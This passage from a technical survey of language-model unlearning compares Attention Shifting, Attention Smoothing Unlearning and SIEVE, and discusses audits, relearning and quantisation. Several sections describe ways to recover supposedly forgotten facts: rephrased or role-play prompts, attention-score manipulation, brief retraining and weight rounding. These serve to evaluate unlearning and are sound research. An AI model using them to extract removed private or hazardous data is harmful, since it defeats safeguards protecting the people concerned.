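$$\hat a_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\,(1-\lambda m_j)}{\sum_n a_{in}\,(1-\lambda m_n)},$$

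where $m_j$ is 1 for a fact-bearing token and 0 for any other, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the suppression. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the first carries the fact. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the first weight shrinks to 0.12. The total is now 0.52, and dividing by it gives 0.23, 0.58 and 0.19.

Within one head, this is the same operation as reweighting at inference with a bias of $\ln(1-\lambda)$, which is −1.61 here. The main experiments use $\lambda = 0.99$, which divides the weights of fact-bearing tokens by 100, as PASTA does to unmarked tokens.

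When suppression covers several layers, the target attention map differs from the one a hook would produce. The software takes every layer's attention weights from a single unmodified run of the original model. A hook in the first layer would change the vectors that the second layer receives, and therefore the second layer's attention scores, before any suppression there.

Training then moves the model's own attention weights $A$ towards the target. The forget loss adds up the KL divergence over all layers and heads:

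$$L_{\text{forget}} = \sum_{l,h} \mathrm{KL}\big(A_{l,h}\,\|\,\hat A_{l,h}\big).$$

For the three tokens above, the divergence starts at 0.31 and reaches zero when the model produces the target weights, so training has a natural end, unlike gradient ascent. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the divergence for the same head starts at 1.86. Because the model's own weights come first in the divergence, the loss is especially large when the model keeps attending to a token whose target weight is almost zero.

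On the retain set, the target instead gives content words slightly more weight than before. The total loss is $\alpha L_{\text{forget}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{retain}}$. Adjusting $\alpha$ during training worked better than fixing it. The model's answers about authors it should remember had an overlap of 0.74 with the correct answers, compared with 0.62 to 0.66 for fixed values.

Tan and colleagues freeze the original parameters and train only adapters, which have about 17 million parameters in a model of nearly 7 billion. Editing the full table of attention weights would take too much memory, so they place the adapters after the query and key projections to change the table indirectly. They also tried placing the adapters elsewhere.

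| Place of the adapters | Change in accuracy on forgotten questions (%) | Change in accuracy on retained questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | −98.8 | −1.6 |
| Queries only | −87.6 | −0.9 |
| Keys only | −89.7 | −1.2 |
| Values | −97.9 | −1.8 |
| Output projection | −58.2 | −20.4 |

Surprisingly, an adapter on the values made the model forget almost as completely as adapters on the queries and keys. An adapter on the values can't change any attention weight in its own layer. It changes what the layer writes to the residual stream, and affects the queries and keys of later layers only through that change. Tan and colleagues suggest that many heads do overlapping work, so small changes to the values have a large effect. It's also possible that the forgetting comes as much from altered content as from redirected attention. In that case, the target map is a useful training signal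 but doesn't fully explain the forgetting.

### How well Attention Shifting forgets

The main test was to make a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters forget five authors, covered by 100 questions. In the table, overlap is ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share. Exclusion is how often the tokens of the forgotten answer are missing from the model's five most likely predictions. The first three rival methods also trained the model on answers it should retain. IHL shifts probability from the forgotten token to its closest alternatives, and ULD subtracts the predictions of a small assistant model that has learned the forget set.

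| Method | Overlap with forgotten answers | Exclusion | Forget quality | Accuracy on other authors | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | | | | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| IHL | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| ULD | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Attention Shifting | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

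Attention Shifting and gradient ascent suppressed the answers equally well, but Attention Shifting preserved more of the model's other knowledge, scoring 8 points higher on the other authors and 13 points higher on general knowledge. With ten authors to forget, these gaps grew to 16 and 35 points. IHL kept about as much knowledge as Attention Shifting but hardly suppressed the answers. ULD was at a disadvantage because Tan and colleagues gave every method the same raw data, without the paraphrased examples that ULD normally trains on.

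The method also worked on a larger model and real text. After a 13-billion-parameter Llama model learned answers from PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, Attention Shifting removed 2 to 10 percent of them. The overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones fell by 93 to 98 percent, while overlap on the remaining questions changed by −0.2 to +1.3 percent.

The exception is forget quality, where Attention Shifting scored 0.17, lower than every other method in the table, while ULD scored 0.89. Tan and colleagues argue that this metric doesn't suit their purpose because it gives a high score to a model that behaves as if it never saw the data, and such a model may invent an answer. They prefer a refusal, a minimal answer or silence in fields where made-up facts are dangerous, such as medicine or law.

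This is a reasonable aim, but under the usual definition of unlearning, the retrained model is the right comparison. The reply also fits the metric imperfectly. Forget quality is based on the ratio between the probabilities the model gives to a wrong and a right answer that the tester supplies. Because it doesn't measure what the model writes, a model could refuse every question and still match the retrained model on that ratio. Tan and colleagues also claim that the divergence from the retrained model demonstrates that the output has no similarity with the forgotten knowledge. A low score can't show that, since a model that remembers everything also differs from the retrained one. Their exclusion rate is better evidence for this claim.

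### Silence and invention

To measure hallucination, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each reply with the forgotten answer. A reply counted as a hallucination if it gave plausible but incorrect information. After Attention Shifting, the hallucination rate was 0.00 on the original questions. It stayed low when they changed the questions, at 0.07 for rephrased questions, 0.05 for perturbed ones and 0.07 for ones with added noise.

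The printed replies show how the model avoids inventing things. Asked where one author was born, it replied "Nobody knows." Asked about another's themes, it replied "nobody", and once its whole reply was "blank." One reply about a birth date started normally and then turned into garbled text. None of these replies invents a detail, as ULD did when it answered the birthplace question with "London, England." But "Nobody knows" is still false if taken literally, and an honest refusal would instead state that the model can't answer.

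The zero hallucination rate also depends on strong settings. The rate was 0.62 at $\lambda = 0.2$ and 0.48 at $\lambda = 0.8$, and reached 0.00 only at $\lambda = 0.99$. Tan and colleagues tested nothing between 0.8 and 0.99, although the suppression factor rises from 5 to 100 over that interval. The rate was 0.65 when the method suppressed 20 percent of each sample's tokens, 0.26 at 40 percent, and zero at 60 percent. They explain that moderate suppression flattens attention, which makes the model hallucinate, while extreme suppression removes so many cues that the model can't construct an answer.

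*Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing* (2026) proposes ADU, a narrower way to remove one fact than suppressing most content words everywhere. Before training, ADU identifies a fixed list of recurring routes by which certain positions in the original model draw on the sensitive tokens. It then trains adapters on the attention projections to reduce attention along these routes. Further losses preserve the model's language ability and the attention between neighbouring tokens, so the sensitive word can still function normally in a sentence.

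### Attention Smoothing Unlearning

Zare Zade and colleagues don't choose tokens at all. Their method, Attention Smoothing Unlearning (ASU), makes a "forget-teacher" by raising the softmax temperature $\tau$ in every head of the original model. At the usual setting of 2.3, the scores 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.48, 0.31 and 0.20 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. How fast each weight changes depends on its score:

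$$\frac{\partial a_{ij}}{\partial \tau} = \frac{a_{ij}}{\tau^2}\,\big(\bar s_i - s_{ij}\big),$$

where $\bar s_i$ is the average score, weighted by attention. Tokens that score above the average lose weight and tokens below it gain. In the example the average is 1.58 at first, so only the first token loses.

The model in training, called the student, starts as a copy of the original with normal attention. On the forget set, it learns to predict the same next tokens as the teacher:

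$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y$ is the answer, which has $T$ tokens. On the retain set, training uses one of the usual retain losses, rather than the teacher's output, to preserve the student's old behaviour.

This loss compares predictions and contains no attention weights, so the student may learn flatter attention or reach the same predictions by other means. In an experiment on removing hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security, it had to use other means, because Zare Zade and colleagues trained only the feed-forward parts of three layers. They had the student match the teacher's internal states at one layer. Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions fell from 64.3 to 32.1 percent, while its score on MMLU, a broad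 test of knowledge, fell by one point. RMU, an established method for this task, did slightly better on forgetting. Whether ASU counts as attention editing therefore depends partly on the definition, because it always flattens the teacher's attention but need not change the student's attention parameters.

### Why flattening should remove facts and leave grammar

The method works only if the teacher forgets facts but still writes proper sentences. Zare Zade and colleagues tested this on TOFU, using GPT-4o to separate the words that carry the answer from function words such as "is" and "the". They gave the teacher each question with its correct answer and measured the probability it assigned to each kind of word. As the temperature rose, factual words became improbable much faster than function words.

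Most of the rise came from layers 3 to 8. Flattening the teacher's attention only in layers 6 to 8 produced nearly as good a student as flattening it in every layer. Zare Zade and colleagues see this as a sign that the early layers hold factual associations, as earlier research on editing facts had suggested. A simpler possibility is that almost any disturbance may hurt the prediction of names more, because a name is harder to predict than "the". The experiment included no other disturbance for comparison.

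They also present a theorem that some range of temperatures removes the facts and preserves fluency. It assumes that factual words depend on precise attention to a few tokens and that function words don't. From this they derive the lowest temperature that causes forgetting, $\tau_F$, and the highest that preserves fluency, $\tau_G$. The proof requires $\tau_F \le \tau_G$ but doesn't show this, so the evidence that a useful range exists comes from the experiments.

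Temperatures above 4 almost always produced gibberish, but results were stable between 2.0 and 2.8. The best temperatures for all the TOFU, MUSE and real-person tests were between 2.0 and 2.7.

### ASU on TOFU

Zare Zade and colleagues use two summary scores from 0 to 100 instead of forget quality. Model utility combines six measures on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. Forget efficacy combines five measures on the forgotten authors: the reply's overlap with the correct answer, the probability of that answer, the truth ratio, whether the reply implies the correct answer, and how varied the model's words are. Both scores are harmonic means, so one very low measure makes the score low.

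| Method | Utility, 2 authors forgotten | Forget efficacy, 2 authors | Utility, 20 authors forgotten | Forget efficacy, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.8 | 3.1 | 75.9 | 3.2 |
| NPO | 64.2 | 70.7 | 57.0 | 70.4 |
| Even spread over all tokens | 72.5 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 46.0 |
| Refusal with answer preservation | 75.7 | 60.3 | 74.2 | 61.3 |
| ASU | 77.1 | 83.1 | 73.3 | 78.2 |

ASU has the best balance in both cases, though two other methods keep slightly more utility with 20 authors. Its lead is smaller on the newer Llama-3.1-8B. When that model forgets ten authors, the two scores average 72.9 for ASU and 72.7 for the method that spreads probability evenly.

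Forget efficacy also combines how much a model forgets with how well it writes. With 20 authors to forget, the model trained with the even-spread method gave the correct answer a probability of about 1 percent, and its replies overlapped with the correct ones by 4 percent. With ASU, the figures were 13 percent and 35 percent. The even-spread method still scores lower because its text is repetitive. Without the measure of varied wording, it would score about 96 and ASU about 80. ASU therefore forgets less than the even-spread method, but it still forgets a good deal and leaves the model able to write readable sentences.

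Only 6 percent of the replies implied the correct answer, so the 35 percent overlap is less alarming than it looks. When the test asked for the notable author born in Astana on 7 February 1952, Nikolai Abilov, ASU's reply repeated the wording of the question and ended with "the celebrated author Yevgeny Grinch". Most of the overlap in such a reply comes from the repeated words.

Tan and colleagues would call "Yevgeny Grinch" a hallucination, and their explanation, that flatter attention makes a model invent things, fits ASU's teacher exactly. Zare Zade and colleagues want a fluent reply without the true fact, because gibberish reveals that someone has tampered with the model and may help an attacker extract the information. A model that was never trained on anything about Abilov might well make up a name too. Which method forgets better therefore depends on whether the developer wants the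 model to answer as if it had never learned the fact or to give no answer. The two methods have not been compared on the same test.

Zare Zade and colleagues also combined ASU with training the model to refuse. With 20 authors, this raised forget efficacy to 86.8 and utility to 75.6, both higher than with either method alone. The combination only works for questions and answers, since a refusal makes no sense as the continuation of a news story.

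### Copyrighted text and membership leakage

News stories and books are the subject of *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark that tests whether a model can still recite a text, whether it still knows the facts in it, and whether an outsider can detect that it trained on the text at all. The third test measures privacy leakage. Models usually find text from their training data less surprising than new text. An attacker can use this to separate the forget set from similar text that the model has never seen. The success of the attack is an AUC, for which 0.5 means guessing, and the leakage score compares it with the AUC for a retrained model:

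$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

The ideal score is zero. A large negative score means that the model's output still shows too much familiarity with the forgotten text. If the score is large and positive, the output shows unusually little familiarity with it, which also reveals that the text was in the training data.

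The table shows percentage scores for the versions of each method that use KL divergence as the retain loss. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO.

| Corpus and model | Recited text | Forgotten facts | Leakage | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, original | 57.9 | 64.4 | −99.8 | 55.5 |
| News, retrained | 20.2 | 32.8 | 0.0 | 56.0 |
| News, NPO | 33.0 | 56.2 | −85.7 | 49.3 |
| News, SimNPO | 43.8 | 60.7 | −99.8 | 52.0 |
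| News, ASU | 8.8 | 46.8 | 59.6 | 52.2 |
| Books, original | 99.7 | 47.1 | −57.3 | 69.1 |
| Books, retrained | 14.4 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 68.7 |
| Books, NPO | 54.4 | 36.7 | −54.6 | 61.4 |
| Books, SimNPO | 13.1 | 46.9 | −41.7 | 68.1 |
| Books, ASU | 5.3 | 28.6 | −51.0 | 62.5 |

ASU reduces recitation below the retrained model's level on both corpora, which is more than necessary. It is less effective at removing facts, and on News it leaves the model with clearly more factual knowledge than a retrained model would have, though less than NPO or SimNPO leave.

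ASU's weak point is its leakage scores. On News, it overshoots zero to reach 59.6, or 22.8 in the version that uses ordinary training as its retain loss. On Books, the score is almost the same as the original model's, so an attacker can detect the training data almost as easily as before. Zare Zade and colleagues write that the ordinary-training version gives the strongest forgetting on Books "across all metrics", but its leakage score is −52.3, which is further from zero than SimNPO's −41.7. Gradient ascent came closer still but lost all retained facts. Any single leakage score is only rough evidence. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that the attack behind it is sensitive to how the tester splits the data and can vary widely between random samples.

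### Forgetting real people

The model learns about TOFU's fictitious authors in one late round of training, which may make them easy to remove. In another test, Zare Zade and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget real people it already knew well, using comparable people as the retain set. ASU raised forget efficacy from 36.8 to 79.6 and lowered utility from 61.4 to 55.8. It was the best on both measures among the methods that left the model usable. Zare Zade and colleagues state that it outperformed all other methods on both measures, but their results show that refusal training with preference optimisation reached a higher forget efficacy, up to 83.5, with utility near zero because the model refused nearly everything.

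ASU did less well on abilities unrelated to people. The original model solved 75.5 percent of the mathematics problems in GSM8K. After ASU, it solved 68.8 percent with the KL retain loss and 63.9 percent with ordinary training on retained answers. The larger drop is about 150 problems, far more than chance would explain. MMLU scores fell by less than a point in both versions.

The retained examples were about other people, so they didn't directly protect arithmetic. That can't be the whole reason, because refusal training with answer preservation lost only 2.3 points on GSM8K in the same setting. The flattened teacher also seems to do some harm. Solving a multi-step problem requires picking the right number from earlier lines, and a high temperature weakens that kind of precise attention, but no experiment has tested this explanation.

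### SIEVE and the value side

The third method changes the content that attention moves. *SIEVE* (Goh, Cap and colleagues, 2026) deals with vision-language models, which take a picture and a question as input. Given a portrait, such a model may output the person's name and private details that the picture doesn't show. The task is to make the model forget some facts about a person, such as a date of birth or an illness, and keep others, such as a hobby, so the same face can appear in both the forget set and the retain set.

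Training alternates between the two sets. On forget examples, it lowers the probability of the recorded text by gradient ascent and at the same time pushes the value vectors towards zero:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = -L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \big\lVert V^{(l)} \big\rVert^2,$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss and $V^{(l)}$ holds the value vectors of layer $l$ out of $N$. On retain examples, it trains on the correct answer and penalises any difference between the value vectors and those of a frozen copy of the original model. Only adapters on the value projections change.

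Goh and colleagues argue for acting on values mainly because a token with a value vector of zero contributes nothing to a head's output, however much attention it gets. If training only redirects attention, the content is still there, and someone who controls the software can direct attention back to it. With Attention Shifting, for example, adding $\ln 100$ to the scores of the suppressed tokens would roughly cancel the trained suppression in a head that had learned its target exactly. Goh and colleagues illustrate such an attack with a small example and a case study, but they say the example doesn't establish robustness.

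The method has difficulty with pictures that appear in both the forget set and the retain set. If the picture comes before the question, as it commonly does in these models, its value vectors can't depend on the question, because each position draws only on earlier ones. The same face then has the same value vectors in both sets. The forget loss pulls these vectors towards zero, while the retain loss pulls them back to their original values. With equal weights, the two value losses would leave the vectors halfway between zero and their original values. The method can therefore separate a birth date from a hobby only through the tokens of the question and the answer.

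Goh and colleagues tested SIEVE on MLLMU-Bench, which covers 500 invented people and 153 celebrities. The table gives the percent accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, when it was given the picture. The last column uses reworded questions and altered portraits of the people whose facts the model should have forgotten, so lower is better there too.

| Version | Forget, multiple choice | Forget, fill in the blank | Retain, multiple choice | Retain, fill in the blank | Altered forget questions, multiple choice |
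|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.7 | 28.2 | 43.8 | 29.6 | 50.2 |
| MMUnlearner, an earlier method | 36.6 | 16.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 37.5 |
| SIEVE | 20.1 | 15.6 | 39.2 | 28.0 | 44.4 |
| SIEVE without gradient ascent | 64.4 | 20.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 46.2 |
| SIEVE without value suppression | 57.4 | 26.8 | 40.3 | 17.7 | 40.3 |
| SIEVE without value matching | 15.3 | 13.8 | 18.5 | 8.3 | 14.1 |
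| Keys suppressed instead of values | 21.1 | 9.1 | 34.3 | 5.5 | 49.3 |

Of the complete methods, SIEVE makes the model forget the most on the original questions, and the model keeps most of what it should. Multiple-choice accuracy on the forget set falls from 69.7 to 20.1 percent with both gradient ascent and value suppression. It falls only to 57.4 percent without value suppression and to 64.4 percent without gradient ascent. The two parts evidently reinforce each other, but the forgetting does not come mainly from the values. Value suppression alone has little effect, at least with the value matching that works against it.

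A second limit is that much of what SIEVE learned seems to be tied to particular pictures and wordings. Accuracy fell by less than 6 points on the altered portraits, compared with almost 50 on the originals, and MMUnlearner did better on the altered ones. The problem was smaller when the same model got text-only questions, where accuracy on reworded versions fell from 43.4 to 25.5 percent.

The last row directly compares changing values with changing attention. Suppressing keys made the model forget roughly as much as changing values did, but it nearly destroyed the model's ability to fill in blanks about retained facts. A possible reason is that when all keys shrink to zero, every score becomes zero and every token gets the same attention weight. An infinitely high temperature would have the same effect, so this is a far more drastic change than ASU's temperature of 2.3 or Attention Shifting's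 selective suppression. The comparison therefore suggests that changing values works better than flattening attention completely, but it doesn't show that changing values works better than a well-chosen change to the attention weights.

### Using the targets without training

Attention Shifting and ASU both train a model toward an attention pattern that could also be imposed without training. One could apply the target map or the teacher's temperature to the original model at inference, ask it the forget questions, and compute the same scores as for the trained model. This would be the most direct comparison of reweighting and training, since both would aim at the same attention pattern.

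Neither paper reports how well its target works when applied directly at inference. Tan and colleagues give no such results for their target map, in the main text or the appendices. Zare Zade and colleagues ran their teacher but measured only its uncertainty and the probability it assigned to the correct answers in the forget set. Those measurements show that flattening alone makes the facts less likely, before any training. They don't show the teacher's forget efficacy or utility, so we can't tell how much the student gained or lost by imitating it.

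ULD comes closest to being a competitor in these experiments. Zare Zade and colleagues classify it as an inference-time method, but it acts on the model's output rather than its attention.

A fair live test would also need a rule for when to intervene. A temperature of 2.3 on every prompt would blur the model's attention to everything, which is why Zare Zade and colleagues restrict the teacher to the forget set. Dividing the weights of content words by 100 in every prompt would be worse. A live version therefore needs a filter that detects questions about the forgotten material, while a trained model has to learn that distinction from the forget and retain sets. If the live version were tested with a perfect filter, one that uses the benchmark's own labels, any remaining difference in forgetting would come from how well the trained parameters reproduce the target. Damage to unrelated abilities,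 such as the lost points on GSM8K, would come from training alone, because the live version would leave all other prompts untouched.

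## Testing whether forgotten material is gone

Saying that a model has forgotten a fact can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the model no longer outputs the fact when asked. Benchmarks such as TOFU and MUSE mostly test what a model outputs. A stronger claim is that the model can no longer retrieve the fact, whatever the prompt. The strongest is that its parameters no longer store the fact.

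Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the strongest claim formally. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the trained parameters and $U(\theta)$ the parameters after unlearning. The fact is gone if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information. In other words, the unlearned parameters give no clue to which year was correct. Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so practical tests look for signs that the fact is still there. Finding it refutes the claim, but finding nothing doesn't prove the claim, because a different test might still succeed.

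### Rephrased questions and membership tests

The easiest test is to rephrase the question. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model may pass the standard tests and still reveal a supposedly forgotten fact when someone rewords the question or asks the model to play a role. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites earlier work in which translating the question had the same effect.

Tan and colleagues tested Attention Shifting with altered questions. The replies' overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.02 for the original questions and 0.11 for rephrased ones. The forgotten tokens stayed out of the model's fifty most likely predictions at least 92 percent of the time. They conclude that the method suppresses the underlying memory pathways rather than merely masking them, but a test of outputs can't establish that. They acknowledge in their limitations section that traces may remain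 inside the model and that retraining on the forgotten data can bring the knowledge back.

When a model works as an agent, a fact can appear in places other than its final answer. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) check six places, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the results the tools return. They tested twenty published methods that change the weights, and none demonstrably removed the personal data the model had learned. One method, which trains the model to refuse, withstood their attempts to extract the data, but they could not verify that the data was gone.

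Deeb and Roger point out that a membership test doesn't show whether a model knows a fact, because the model may have learned it from another text. Conversely, the membership test behind MUSE's leakage score still detected the MUSE books after Attention Smoothing Unlearning, although the model recited little of them. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) adds that such tests don't measure how much information unlearning removed.

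### Reading internal states

An auditor with access to the model's internal states can look for a fact that never reaches the output. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, do this with three models: the original, the unlearned one, and one trained without the forget set. They run the original on a question and its correct answer, replace its internal state at one layer with the state from another model, and measure how far the log-probability of the answer falls. Let $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$ be the fall at layer $l$ when the state comes from the model trained without the forget set, and $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$ the fall when it comes from the unlearned model. The depth score is

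$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}\, r_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}}, \qquad r_l = \frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}} \ \text{ limited to the range 0 to 1},$$

summed over the layers where $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$ exceeds a small threshold. In one example, the falls at layer 13 were 1.299 and 0.299, so $r_{13}$ is 0.23. The original model could still read most of the fact from the unlearned model's state.

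A simpler probe can mislead, as in the same example. Measured with the logit lens, which converts an internal state directly into word predictions using the model's final layer, the fact appeared 80 percent erased, while patching gave 21 percent. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning can shift the internal states so that they can't be decoded directly by the final layer but can still be decoded by the layers in between. Across 60 models trained with or without the forget set, patching distinguished the two groups slightly better than the logit lens did (AUROC 0.971 against 0.927).

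Depth and membership scores can disagree widely. On scales where 1 is best, one NPO model scored 0.88 for membership and 0.62 for depth. A model unlearned with UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own adjusted predictions, scored 0.09 for membership and 0.87 for depth.

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) audited 398 public models unlearned on TOFU with eight methods. The researchers asked about forgotten authors and kept the questions on which the model did not output the author's name. They then estimated which words the states in the middle and later layers would produce, and checked whether part of the name was among the top ten. In 85 percent of the models, the name appeared more often than in a model trained without the forget set. On a scale where that model scores 0 and the original model scores 1, the median was 0.69 overall, 0.00 for NPO and 1.00 for plain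 refusal training.

Neither audit included Attention Shifting or Attention Smoothing Unlearning, and both might overstate how much such methods remove. The audits read the states that a model computes while processing a question. If a head no longer carries a fact to the position being read, the state there may show no trace of the fact even though the parameters still store it.

### Retraining on related facts

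Brief retraining tests the parameters more directly. Deeb and Roger divided the forgotten facts into five groups, retrained the unlearned model on four of them and tested it on the fifth. They chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, so improvement on the fifth group should come from knowledge the model already had. They then divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

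Llama 3 8B recovered at least 88 percent of its original accuracy on facts from its original training after each of three unlearning methods. The methods were gradient ascent combined with training on retained data, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal states. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for part of the figure. With four choices and an original accuracy of 60 percent, guessing alone would recover 42 percent of that accuracy.

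Song and colleagues ran a similar test on TOFU, retraining on some forgotten authors and asking about others. They counted an answer as revived if its overlap with the correct answer rose from less than half of the original model's to at least half.

| Unlearned models | Depth score | Answers revived |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain training, shallow | 0.34 | 80.0% |
| The same method, deep | 0.97 | 2.5% |
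| RMU, shallow | 0.17 | 69.5% |
| RMU, deep | 0.99 | 0.0% |

The settings can therefore matter more than the method. RMU's deep result also differs sharply from the 88 percent recovery on Llama 3. This may be because the model learns about TOFU's fictitious authors in a late round of training, and Deeb and Roger found signs that tests on such material overestimate how robust unlearning is. Song and colleagues list no utility score for the deep RMU models, so these models may also have lost other abilities. The same doubt applies to the TOFU results for Attention Shifting and Attention Smoothing Unlearning, whose main experiments include no relearning test.

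The internal audit partly predicted recovery. Models with more accessible names needed fewer retraining steps to recover (a rank correlation of −0.70) and revived more answers (+0.35). But among models that had passed a lenient output test, the correlation with revived answers was only +0.18. The audit also could not predict which individual facts would return.

Training a model to lower its audit score reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.55 but raised the share of revived answers from 28 to 39 percent. A similar caution applies to attention maps. Attention Shifting trains the attention weights towards a target, so a low weight on a fact-bearing token shows that the training reached its target but does not show that the fact is gone.

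### Lower numerical precision

People often round a model's weights to 4 or 8 bits to save memory, a process called quantisation. This can undo unlearning by accident. With $N$ bits, the rounded values are spaced

$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

apart. If the largest weight is 200, the spacing is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 10 to 11. At 4 bits both values round to 0 and the change disappears, while at 8 bits they round to 9.4 and 10.9. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation: when this happens to enough weights, the rounded unlearned model is nearly identical to the rounded original.

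*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the MUSE benchmark to measure the effect. Methods that also protected the knowledge a model was meant to keep left, on average, 21 percent of the material they should have removed at full precision, and 83 percent at 4 bits. The table shows the percentage overlap between the models' output and the Harry Potter novels they should have forgotten.

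| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with KL retain loss | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with KL retain loss | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO with ordinary retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

The retrained model is the important control. Rounding did not make it recite the novels, so the text the other models recited again after rounding must have been in their weights.

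Larger weight changes survive rounding better. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the forgotten text. With gradient ascent and the KL retain loss, recitation then stayed near 16 percent at full precision and at 4 bits. But with ordinary retain training instead of the KL loss, the score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

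Attention Shifting stores its change in adapters. If a developer merges them into the main weights and rounds the result, small changes may vanish in the same way. Keeping the adapters in a separate full-precision file avoids this, but anyone with the files can delete the adapters and recover the original model.

### Where a model stores its facts

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes the standard account, in which attention heads move information between positions and feed-forward layers retrieve stored facts. Given "Michael Jordan plays", early heads bring information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". A feed-forward layer there responds to the full name and adds information about basketball to the residual stream. Later heads carry that information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Suppressing the later heads' attention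 to "Jordan" blocks only this transfer, so the feed-forward layer still retrieves the information about basketball.

Several findings support this account. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) built feed-forward layers that store a chosen set of facts. A transformer could use these facts with over 99 percent accuracy, which shows that such storage can work, though the transformer was modified and its attention had little room to store facts itself. Unlearned models also provide evidence. A feed-forward layer adds up stored vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. According to Lee and colleagues, a 2024 study by Yihuai Hong and colleagues found that unlearning by fine-tuning changed these coefficients in the final layers but left the stored vectors intact.

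Other evidence suggests that storage varies between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models by disabling attention or feed-forward layers at the last token of a name. In GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, recall depended mainly on early feed-forward layers. In most Qwen models, disabling early attention layers also caused a large drop. In a second test, however, cutting the attention layer with the strongest effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B reduced the measured contribution to recall by only 8 percent, compared with 84 percent for the corresponding feed-forward layer. Choe and colleagues think information bypassed the cut through other attention layers, and they trust the first test more. But the first test can't show whether early attention layers store facts or only carry information between tokens, because disabling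 them also stops information about the first part of a name from reaching the last token.

Attention can in principle select facts without any feed-forward layer. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves this with a construction that places a subject's facts in the subject's token vector and uses a separate attention head to select each type of fact. The proof doesn't show that trained language models work this way.

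Reweighting at inference leaves every stored fact in place, whichever account is right. With training, the result depends on which parameters change. Adapters on queries and keys redirect attention but leave the feed-forward layers intact, so under the standard account the facts remain. Attention Smoothing Unlearning is harder to classify. Zare Zade and colleagues leave the teacher's feed-forward layers unchanged, but the student may imitate the teacher either by changing stored facts or by only blocking access to them.

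### Released weights and hosted models

A run-time change gives no protection once other people have the weights, because the weight file doesn't include the change. These people can also retrain the model, round its weights or read its internal states. A developer who releases weights therefore needs evidence for the strongest claim, that the parameters no longer store the fact.

Users of a hosted model can usually only send prompts and read replies. If the host controls the software and doesn't offer fine-tuning, it may be enough that no prompt makes the model reveal the fact. In Yu and colleagues' tests, only a run-time method that corrupts the model's input achieved selective forgetting. This supports run-time protection in general, but not reweighting attention in particular.

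The protection must also cover everything users can see. In one case, a filter removed a date of birth from the agent's answers, but the date remained visible in database lookup results. When the secret was in the prompt or in documents the agent could search, it leaked on 22 to 86 percent of queries. Changing the weights cannot remove a secret from either place. A run-time change also leaves the data with the host, so it may not satisfy a legal duty to erase the data, and stolen weights would still contain the fact.

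### A checklist

The best comparison is a model trained without the forgotten data and given the same test. A host that exposes only the model's text output can concentrate on the first step, while a developer who releases the weights needs to do all six.

| Step | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Ask original, rephrased and translated questions, and read every output users can see | The fact appears more often than in the comparison model |
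| Run a membership test on several random splits of the data | The result consistently differs from the comparison model's |
| Patch internal states | The depth score is below about 0.77, the threshold that Lee and colleagues found for a small Llama model on TOFU |
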